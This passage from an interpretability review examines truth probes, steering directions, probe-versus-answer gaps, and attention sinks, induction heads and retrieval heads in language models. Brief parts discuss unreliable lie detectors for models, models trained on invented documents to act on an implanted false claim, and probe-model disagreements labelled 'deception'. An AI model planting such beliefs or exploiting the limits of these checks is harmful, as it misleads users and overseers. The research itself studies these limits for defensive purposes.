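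The models also rejected paraphrases and were more lenient when the speaker was reading the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet instead of asserting it, so they weren't just recognising a string of words. With reasoning switched on, this change of context raised acceptance by an average of 53 percentage points, compared with 6 points for coherent sentences.

To test whether the models were reasoning about the speaker's beliefs, Zheng and colleagues described a person who has evidence that it is raining but believes that it isn't, and asked what that person could say. The models chose only "It is not raining". But when asked who might say Moore's sentence, they included this same person. A listener who imagined what the speaker would say should give matching answers to the two questions. Mismatches were more common when the models used reasoning, and some models named Moore in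 more than 89% of their written reasoning. The team concludes that the models apply a rule they have learned about such sentences. A model can therefore give sensible answers about what speakers believe without working out those beliefs, and we can learn little from its answers about whether it has beliefs of its own.

Cooney and colleagues find that current lie detectors are too unreliable to support high confidence in claims about what a particular model believes. They also point out that testing these detectors is circular, because researchers must already know what a model believes before they can label its statements as lies.

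### What an outside observer could tell apart

Suppose a probe marks "Cakes bake best at 450°F" as true midway through a conversation with a model whose training history is unknown. An observer can reword the sentence to see whether the score depends on its exact form. The observer can also remove the earlier messages. If this lowers the score more than removing irrelevant text of the same length does, the conversation established the claim. If the model is playing a chef from another century, the observer can end the role-play and repeat the test.

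The observer can also dispute the claim, or ask the model, without mentioning temperatures, to write the control program for an oven. Slocum and colleagues used tasks like this one, and models trained on the false documents usually acted on the implanted claim. If the model defends 450°F and programs the oven to use it, the observer has good reason to say the model treats the claim as true.

The observer can check separately whether the claim is true by baking a cake. But the observer may not be able to tell from the model's vectors whether it learned the claim from real cookbooks or from invented documents, because probes fitted to find implanted falsehoods missed the most plausible ones. This matters most for claims nobody can yet check. If a probe gives a high score to an untested medical hypothesis, the observer can't tell whether the model has drawn a sound conclusion from the evidence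 or absorbed a plausible error from its training text.

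## Whether the model acts on the signal

To test the use condition, researchers change the signal inside the model and observe what happens to the output.

Suppose researchers push a model's vectors towards "false" while it processes "Lima is in Peru", and then ask whether the statement is true. If the model uses the signal, its answer should change from yes to no, not to something unrelated. The model should still predict other text about as well as before, because a push that damaged everything would change this answer too. A push of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect. Matching size is only a rough control, since two pushes of the same size can disturb a model to very different degrees. A stricter test also matches how much the two pushes change the model's predictions on unrelated text.

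### Making false statements count as true

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran an early test of this kind on three Llama 2 models. They used fixed templates to write thousands of simple statements on subjects where the models were very likely accurate. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability in the 70B model.

| Set | Example | Correlation |
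|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" (false) | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | "The city of Paris is not in France" (false) | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false) | 0.95 |
| Negated Spanish words | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" (true) | −0.89 |

In the negated sets, likely text tends to be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. A probe that works on both affirmative and negated sets therefore can't just be detecting likely text. As a further control, the researchers collected 10,000 texts that contained no factual claims and ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token.

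Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide where to look for the truth signal. One prompt labelled two example statements as TRUE or FALSE and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced one vector at a time with the matching vector from a second prompt, in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", making the statement true. In the 13B model, this moved the answer towards TRUE at three places. The vectors at the city's name probably represented the city, and those at the end of the prompt already contained the answer. They chose the third place, the last word of the statement and its full stop, where the model has processed the whole statement but not yet the request for a verdict.

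Logistic regression, the usual method for fitting a probe, finds the direction that best separates the labelled examples. A simpler method subtracts the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones. Probes fitted by the two methods classified the statements about Spanish words with similar accuracy.

To compare the directions, the researchers added each one to the vectors of false statements about Spanish words, subtracted it from those of true statements, and had the model label each statement. They expressed the effect as a fraction, as in activation patching. A value of 0 means the intervention changed nothing, and a value of 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

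| Direction fitted on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

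In the 13B model, the difference of averages had at least about twice the effect of logistic regression, although the probes were similarly accurate. When Marks and Tegmark added "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" statements in the training data, the probes became more accurate on Spanish words, but the effect of the difference of averages on false statements fell from 0.71 to 0.26.

The experiment is good evidence that the model uses information along these directions when a prompt asks whether a statement is true, but weaker evidence that this information represents truth. The direction from likely and unlikely text was a poor truth classifier overall, yet it had an effect of 0.70 in one test. Nearly all the likely affirmative statements about Spanish words are true, so pushing towards "likely" and pushing towards "true" should have similar results. The same intervention on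 negated statements would have distinguished between these two effects. The prompts also asked directly for a verdict, so we can't tell whether the model uses the signal when it writes without being asked for one.

### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested the effect on free-form answers to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. They fitted a separate probe to the output of each attention head in LLaMA 7B. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best classified 83.3% of answers correctly. As the model wrote each token, they shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes in the "true" direction. In their preferred setting, they shifted 48 heads, each by 15 times the standard deviation of its output along that direction.

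The table shows results for LLaMA and two assistants built on it. The middle column gives the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model that always replied "I have no comment" would score zero.

| Model | Truthful answers | Truthful × informative | Loss on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 2.16 → 2.48 |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 2.56 → 2.92 |
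| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 2.63 → 3.36 |

These gains are large, but steering also raised Vicuna's loss on ordinary text by 0.73, which means its perplexity doubled from about 14 to about 29. Stronger steering also made models reply "I have no comment" more often. Without steering, LLaMA answered 49.5% of questions truthfully when the prompt contained example questions with truthful answers.

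In a separate comparison, a push in a random direction raised LLaMA's share of truthful answers only from 31.6% to 32.3%. The probe's direction raised it to 36.3%, and the difference of averages raised it to 45.1%. This agrees with the Llama 2 results, but the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the random push also changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less than the difference of averages did. The model improved less at ranking ready-made answers than at writing its own, giving the right option the highest probability on 28.8% of questions, up from 25.7%.

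Steering with the same directions also helped a little on other tests, such as Natural Questions, where accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3%. All these models are far weaker than current ones. Neither experiment from 2023 compared directions when they worsened performance on unrelated text by the same amount.

### Good probes and good pushes

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made this comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They studied a whole range of directions between a good classifier and the difference of averages:

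w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average vectors of true and false statements, Σ is the covariance matrix within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction gives little weight to dimensions in which statements of the same group vary a lot, and as λ grows, it approaches the difference between the two averages.

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, and true statements score 2 higher on average than false ones in each. Within each group, the values are normally distributed, with a variance of 9 in the first dimension and 1 in the second.

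| λ | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 9) | 0.93 |
| 5, the average variance | (3, 7) | 0.89 |
| Very large | (1, 1) | 0.81 |

True and false statements differ equally in both dimensions, but the best probe nearly ignores the first because it is noisy. A push along the probe's direction, (1, 9), therefore barely changes the first dimension. If later layers use both dimensions, a push along (1, 1) should work better.

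To compare directions fairly, the researchers measured how much each push changed the model's next-token probabilities on neutral Wikipedia sentences, and compared the directions' effects at the same level of change. For truthfulness, the effect was the change in the model's preference for the right answer over the best wrong one on TruthfulQA. They also tested sentiment, using Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops.

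In all three models and for both concepts, the direction that worked best as a probe was different from the one that worked best for steering. Probes worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of averages. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction close to the difference of averages. When steering truthfulness, the direction at λ equal to the average variance had only 21–64% of the effect of the difference of averages. The pattern also held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

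Which direction works best for steering is less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27–56% more effect than the difference of averages, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering test used matching texts. For truthfulness, no direction was clearly better than the difference of averages. The truth directions were derived from and tested on TruthfulQA questions, so they may partly reflect how that benchmark words its true answers.

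These results suggest that a model may still use a signal even if pushing along a probe's direction does little. The direction may work well for reading the signal but poorly for changing it. This could be why the imagined probe classified "Lima is in Peru" but pushing along its direction barely changed the parcel label.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

Li and colleagues reported that probes on LLaMA 7B classified answers about 40 points more accurately than the model answered questions. They took this to mean that the model contained information it didn't express. But the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because guessing between "true" and "false" is right half the time, whereas guessing a free answer is usually wrong.

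*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) made the tasks more alike by giving both the model and the probe two possible answers. The table shows the accuracy for GPT-J. The last column uses a weighted average of the model's and the probe's probabilities, with weights chosen on separate questions.

| Questions | Model's answer | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
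| SciQ: science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK: true and false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe was better on all three sets, but this doesn't mean the model usually had a clear right answer inside and gave a wrong one. Liu and colleagues compared how confident the probe and the model were when they disagreed. Often the model was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure. In other cases, each did well on questions where the other was uncertain, which explains why combining them helped on SciQ. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many confident errors. The researchers call such cases "deception", following earlier work, but don't claim that the model intends to deceive.

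The CREAK gap may also come from the prompt. An accuracy of 50.4% is no better than guessing, and the team used only one prompt format for each of its main experiments. The probe also learned from many labelled examples, while the model had to answer without any. When the team trained GPT-2 XL on the questions, its answers were more accurate than the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but still less accurate by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

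### Right answers that the model rarely gives

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues had models answer each question 30 times. Asked which town in south-east Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral 7B answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once. The team then used a probe to pick one of the 30 answers. The probe read the vector at the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut, because the signal was strongest there.

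Choosing answers this way improved accuracy on trivia, arithmetic problems and a test of pronouns. The gain was small for questions the model mostly got right, but it reached 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions where its answers were mostly wrong or varied widely. But these groups exaggerate the benefit. If researchers select questions because the most common answer is wrong, any method that sometimes picks a different answer has an advantage over taking the most common one.

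In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define a model as having "hidden knowledge" of a question if a score based on its internal vectors ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than any score based on its output probabilities. For each question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and measure the share of pairs in which the right one scores higher. They illustrate this with Gemma 2 9B and the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

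| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

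The probe scores both right answers higher than all the wrong ones. But it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half, so this counts as perfect knowledge only because the definition depends on the order of the scores and not their size.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. On average, the probe scored 40% higher in relative terms than the best output-based method. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was right, yet the probe ranked the right answer first when the team added it to the list.

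How surprising this is depends on the number of wrong answers. A random score would rank the right answer first 20% of the time with four wrong answers, as in the Volvo example, but only 1% of the time with 99.

The practical gain was also modest. On average, the models' ordinary answers were right for 21.2% of the questions. Choosing the most probable of the sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%. When the list of possible answers always included the right one, the probe's choice was right in 32.0% of cases, so much of the possible gain depends on whether the model produces the right answer.

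### Unused, outweighed or supplied by the probe

The gap between probe results and the model's answers could arise because the model doesn't use the signal, because other influences on its output outweigh the signal, or because the probe computes something that the model doesn't.

The probe probably accounts for much of the gap that Liu and colleagues found, given how well the model did after training on the same examples. It explains less of the Volvo case. Gekhman and colleagues fitted their linear probe on other questions, so it can't have learned who makes the B58 from them. It may have learned how to combine several weak clues in the vector into one score, and the model may never combine them that way. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred poorly between tasks that need different skills, rarely doing better than a score based on output probabilities. This also suggests that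 part of a probe's success depends on examples of the particular task.

The steering experiments make it likely that the signal has some influence, but they often use unnaturally large shifts. A shift of 15 standard deviations is far outside the normal range of a head's output, so it shows that later layers can respond to the signal, but not that they respond much at its usual strength.

The probe may also read information that the model computes too late to affect the answer. In both studies of repeated answers, it reads a vector computed after the answer is already in the text. That vector doesn't exist yet when the model chooses between "BMW" and "Volvo", so a wrong answer needn't mean that the model failed to use a signal it already had. People likewise recognise names that they can't recall, and Gekhman and colleagues make a similar comparison with having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

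Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring truth. If so, strengthening the truth signal should produce more correct answers, but the results are mixed. Ravfogel and colleagues found that pushing Llama 3 8B towards "true" tended to make correct answers more likely after misleading sentences. Ying and colleagues found that strengthening their general truth direction slightly favoured wrong answers.

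The evidence for competing influences is better when the alternative is declining to answer. Sadeghi and Becker pushed models towards answering "unknown" on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. Among questions where no attempt was right, they looked separately at wrong answers that changed between attempts and wrong answers that the model kept repeating.

| Rise in the share of "I don't know" replies, in percentage points | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
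|---|---|---|---|
| Changing wrong answers | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Changing wrong answers, random push | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Repeated wrong answers | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Right answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The random push had the same side effect on neutral text, so general disturbance can't explain the result. A stronger signal for "unknown" can evidently overcome a weak tendency to give a particular answer, but rarely a strong one. Strengthening the signal did not help the models find right answers. Where the ordinary answer was wrong but another attempt had been right, the push corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of answers in the three models, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for a random push.

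Late recognition, in which the model recognizes a correct answer only once it is written, probably explains Gekhman and colleagues' results on factual questions better than an ignored signal does. In every test, P(True), for which the model judges an answer it is given, was a better guide to correctness than the probability of the model writing that answer. In Llama, it was nearly as good as the probe. The model can therefore use some of this information when prompted to check an answer, even if it couldn't use it to produce the answer.

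## What attention weights select

Attention looks a lot like a detector of relevance, though transformers have no comparable part for truth. People often describe attention as the way a model selects which earlier words matter. Even *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020), which warns against reading too much into attention weights, introduces them as "relevance". Whether this description is accurate depends on what relevance means.

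### Three kinds of relevance

A token has predictive relevance if knowing it changes the best prediction of the next token, given the rest of the text. Suppose a text reads "The red key opens the shed. The blue key opens the garage. To get into the shed, take the". If a model gives "red" a probability of 0.9 as the next token, but 0.1 when someone blanks out the earlier "red", that earlier token reduces the loss by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The average reduction over all texts is the mutual information between the token and the next one, given everything else. A token's relevance therefore depends on the rest of the text. If the text stated twice that the red key opens the shed, blanking out one copy would change nothing, so neither copy would have predictive relevance on its own.

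Information has question relevance if learning it should change how likely one thinks each possible answer to a question is. For example, "The red key opens the shed" is relevant to the question of which key opens the shed, even when the text is now about the weather. Predictive relevance depends instead on what comes next in the text.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed relevance theory to explain how people understand one another. In their theory, information is relevant to a particular person. It is more relevant the greater its cognitive effects, such as a new conclusion or an abandoned assumption, and less relevant the more effort that person needs to process it.

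| Information | Predictive relevance | Question relevance (which key opens the shed?) | Sperber and Wilson's relevance to someone at the shed door |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The red key opens the shed", before "take the" | High | Yes | High |
| The same sentence, in a text now about the weather | Almost none | Yes | High |
| The same sentence, on page 300 of a manual | Depends on the next token | Yes | Lower, because it takes effort to find |
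| Every line so far has begun with a date, and a new line is starting | High | No | None |

The cross-entropy loss rewards a model only for using information that helps predict the next token. It rewards attention to information that bears on a question when the text goes on to answer that question, and post-training adds many such texts. It doesn't reward saving effort, because it doesn't penalize computation and a standard transformer applies the same layers to every token.

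### What a weight leaves out

An attention weight measures how well a query matches a key compared with the other keys. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the first token gets a weight of 0.83 whether the scores are 2, −1, −1, −1 and −1 or −2, −5, −5, −5 and −5. Because the weights always sum to 1, they can't show that nothing in the text matches the query.

The weight also says nothing about what the head copies. Kobayashi and colleagues write a head's output at position i as

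yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight on position j, and f(xⱼ) is the vector available for copying from there, after the value and output matrices. They measure a token's contribution by the length of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ). In this invented example, a head at "is" gives most of its weight to "The":

| Token | Weight | Length of f(x) | Contribution | Contribution after deleting "The" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
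| The | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| capital | 0.03 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| of | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| France | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| is | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

"The" has more than five times the weight of "France" but contributes less than a seventh as much to the head's output. Deleting "The" would still have a large effect, because the remaining weights would have to sum to 1, so every other contribution would grow fivefold. A large weight on a vector close to zero therefore reduces the head's output.

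A vector with a small attention weight can also contribute more than one with a large weight, if it is long enough. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) points out that a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 counts for twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

Kobayashi and colleagues examined BERT, which reads in both directions, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads give large weights to a marker that separates paragraphs, although changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. The marker's vectors were short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. Common words also had shorter vectors, which reduced their contribution. A word's frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight.

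A large contribution from one head may not affect the output much, because other heads or MLPs can cancel or duplicate it. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it failed. Among the prompts that caused most failures, the average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both groups, and the average weight on the forbidden word was 0.012 in successes and 0.011 in failures. These averages over all heads don't predict whether the model will follow the instruction, though they could hide a few heads that behaved differently.

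### Is attention an explanation?

The best-known dispute about attention weights concerns BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions and builds a vector for each word. A single attention step averages these vectors, and the network uses the average to classify the text.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. These include how much removing the word changes the prediction, and the gradient, which estimates the effect of a tiny change to the word while the weights stay fixed. To compare how these measures rank words, they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their datasets, which included film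 reviews, news and hospital notes.

In a simpler network that processes each word separately, τ was much higher (0.48 to 0.84). A likely reason is that a BiLSTM's vector for one word also contains information about its neighbours, so attention to that position isn't attention to that word alone. The same problem affects transformers above the first layer. The studies of factual recall showed that the vector at "France" soon contains much more than the name.

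Jain and Wallace also found that different weights could produce the same prediction, contrary to what they expected. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had the highest weight. A different set of weights, highest on "was", gave the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Hospital notes on patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words indicate the diagnosis.

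Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text. A network can turn 179 words, the average length of a film review, into a single number in many ways, so it's not surprising that other weights also work. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one good explanation.

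They then tested whether these tasks need attention at all. On two sets of news articles, networks that had to weight all words equally classified almost as well as ordinary ones. Their F1 scores, on which 1 is perfect, were 0.960 instead of 0.964 on one set and 0.934 instead of 0.942 on the other. They concluded that "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both sets.

For the remaining tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM and imposed them on a simple network that looks at each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help this network. The last row uses weights from a second BiLSTM, trained to make the same predictions as the first with attention weights as different as possible.

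| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the BiLSTM trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. But the copying networks match the original predictions with very different weights, which supports Jain and Wallace on another point. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should make researchers hesitate to treat the weights as a faithful explanation, meaning one that gives the actual causes of a prediction. They think the weights can still offer a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to a person.

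*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that similar copying networks, trained for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, did not learn to use different weights. Weights may be harder to replace when a task depends on finding a particular passage. All this evidence comes from networks with one attention step. Language models have hundreds of attention heads, whose weights are even harder to interpret as an explanation.

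### Attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted to run models on endless text with limited memory. They tried the obvious method of keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. With the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158, which means its predictions were useless. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40.

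The first four tokens of a book usually give little information about a page much further on. Replacing them with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B gives a great deal of weight to the first token in all but the two lowest layers, and called such tokens attention sinks. They explain this by noting that a head's attention weights must add up to one even when no token is a good match, and the first token can receive the excess weight because every later position can attend to it. Deleting it then inflates the contributions of all other tokens, as in the example with "The".

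In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) confirmed that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. On ordinary text, 99% of this model's heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. On sequences of random tokens, where no token helps to predict another, 91% of heads still did. Post-training made almost no difference.

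Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that heads that do so little benefit a model because their sinks prevent over-mixing, in which many layers of averaging make the vectors at different positions too similar. When they changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other vectors if they had removed the marker that starts the text.

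The theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common as the training texts grew longer. The Llama 3.1 family also fits. The last column gives the share of heads whose average weight on the first token is above 0.8.

| Model | Heads | Strong sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% |
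| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% |

One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B shows the purpose of an attention sink. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it and copies a long vector. Otherwise, the head attends to the start marker, which has the shortest vector, so it adds almost nothing.

Other explanations concern training. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) points out that sinks also concentrate the corrections made during training, because a token that many positions attend to receives corrections from all of them. This may explain the extreme activations that usually accompany sinks better than the sinks themselves. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), weakening these corrections suppressed the extreme activations but left the sinks in place.

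Designers can also remove sinks. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that scores each token separately, so the weights no longer had to sum to 1, and found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept softmax but multiplied each head's output by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. A gate near 0 switches the head off directly. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Prediction improved slightly, and perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76 in their 15-billion-parameter model.

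Barbero and colleagues suspect that sinks are a necessary side effect of training capable models on long texts. The gated models suggest that a model needs some way to switch heads off, and that a sink is only one such way. These models are also the clearest evidence that the weight on a sink has nothing to do with relevance, since a model can lose nearly all of that weight and predict better.

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, however, that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. Interpreting a large attention weight on an early token therefore requires checking that token's value vector.

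### Induction heads

Some heads do select what helps to predict the next token. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", an induction head promotes "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the general pattern as completing A with B because B followed A earlier in the text. In the simplest version, this takes two heads in different layers:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer copies information about the token just before. The vector at "sat" now records that "cat" came before it.
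2. At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches vectors that record "cat" as the previous token, so most of the weight goes to "sat".
3. The head copies "sat" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next token.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models depend on induction heads. The researchers gave three models artificial token sequences that they could learn only from the prompt, then set the output of all these heads to zero. Accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but became much less accurate. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect.

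We would expect a loss that rewards predictive relevance to produce induction heads, because text repeats itself. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives how training produces them in a simplified transformer, and finds that the time until one appears grows with the square of the length of the text.

Induction heads don't need to represent what a question is about or whether a statement is true. If the prompt contains the sentence "The capital of France is Lyon," an induction head will promote "Lyon" as the next word when "The capital of France is" appears again.

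### Retrieval heads

Heads that find the answer to a question in a long text are better candidates for selecting text by its relevance to the question. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified them with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide a short passage in a long, unrelated text and ask the model a question that the passage answers.

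*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains how to score a head on this test. The head counts as copying a token in the hidden passage if that token has the head's largest weight when the model writes the same token in its answer. The retrieval score is the share of the passage that the head copies, averaged over many tests. A head that copies 6 of 8 tokens in one test and 2 of 8 in another scores 0.5.

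Models derived from the same base model use the same retrieval heads, even after further training on long texts or conversations, so the ability to retrieve apparently comes from training on text prediction. Some methods that compress long texts to save memory lead to factual errors, which the 2024 paper attributes to the loss of retrieval heads. This suggests that models depend on these heads, although the methods may also discard other information the answer requires.

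The score misses heads that select useful information without copying it word for word, such as a date from which the model works out someone's age. It also can't distinguish a head that selects text because it answers the question from one that selects text because it is out of place, since the hidden passage is the only one that fits the question.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, selected heads differently, by measuring how much attention each head directs from the question to the text in a handful of examples from realistic tasks. They then added up the selected heads' weights on each passage and gave the model only the passages with the highest totals. On two tasks that require combining several pieces of information, this improved performance by over 10% compared with giving the model the whole text.

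The weights of a few well-chosen heads can therefore be a good guide to which passages are relevant to a question. The improvement also suggests that the model didn't fully use this selection itself, perhaps because other heads brought in distracting material. A separate program added up the weights and removed the other passages, so the result shows that the information is usable but doesn't show that the model's ordinary answers depend on these heads.

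### Which heads select by relevance

To justify calling a head a detector of relevance, researchers should change what is relevant and check whether the head's attention weights change too. In the text about the two keys, they could ask about the garage instead of the shed and change nothing else. A head that tracks relevance to the question should move its weight from "red" to "blue", and what it copies should change accordingly. Disabling such heads should also make the answers worse, while disabling the same number of other heads should not.

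Induction heads come closest to passing this test for predictive relevance. By definition, they attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and the experiment with artificial sequences compared them with random heads. The evidence for question relevance is strongest for query-focused heads, because Zhang and colleagues chose them for their response to a question and then used their weights to find helpful passages. The evidence for retrieval heads will remain weaker until a test includes several hidden passages and asks about only one. None of these results concerns relevance in Sperber and Wilson's sense, which would require a head's attention to increase with what a passage contributes and decrease with the effort of processing it.

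Most heads in the largest Llama model are strong sinks, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that researchers now call sink-dominated heads "dormant" or "garbage". But a head can be dormant on one text and active on another. Gemma's apostrophe head, for example, would look useless if tested only on sentences without apostrophes.

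## Judging what is relevant to a question

An attention weight shows how much a head draws on a passage. People can also ask a model whether a passage answers a question, and those who evaluate search engines increasingly rely on such judgments. According to *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), Microsoft's Bing has used them since late 2022. But irrelevant text may affect a model's answers even if the model can recognise that it is irrelevant.

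### How a model reaches a verdict

*How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* used activation patching to trace relevance judgments in the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. Liu and colleagues took 100 queries from each of two search datasets, MS MARCO and Natural Questions. Each query came with a document that human annotators had judged relevant, and the researchers added an irrelevant one from the top 100 results of BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query.

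The researchers used two prompts. In one, they showed the model a single document and asked whether it answered the query. In the other, they showed two documents and asked whether the first was more relevant. The correct answer was "yes" in the clean run. For the corrupted run, they replaced the single document with an irrelevant one or reversed the order of the pair, which made the correct answer "no".

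A component's effect was the share of the gap between the two runs that patching it closed. The gap was the difference between the runs in the score of "yes" minus the score of "no". The effects moved through the prompt from earlier to later layers.

| Patched tokens | Where the effect is largest | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The earliest layers, especially MLPs | 0.64 for the first MLP (two documents) |
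| Query | Early to middle layers | About 0.1 for the strongest single heads |
| Instruction | Middle layers, more in attention than in MLPs | |
| Last token | Layer 15 of 32 onwards | 0.35 for attention in layer 15 (one document) |

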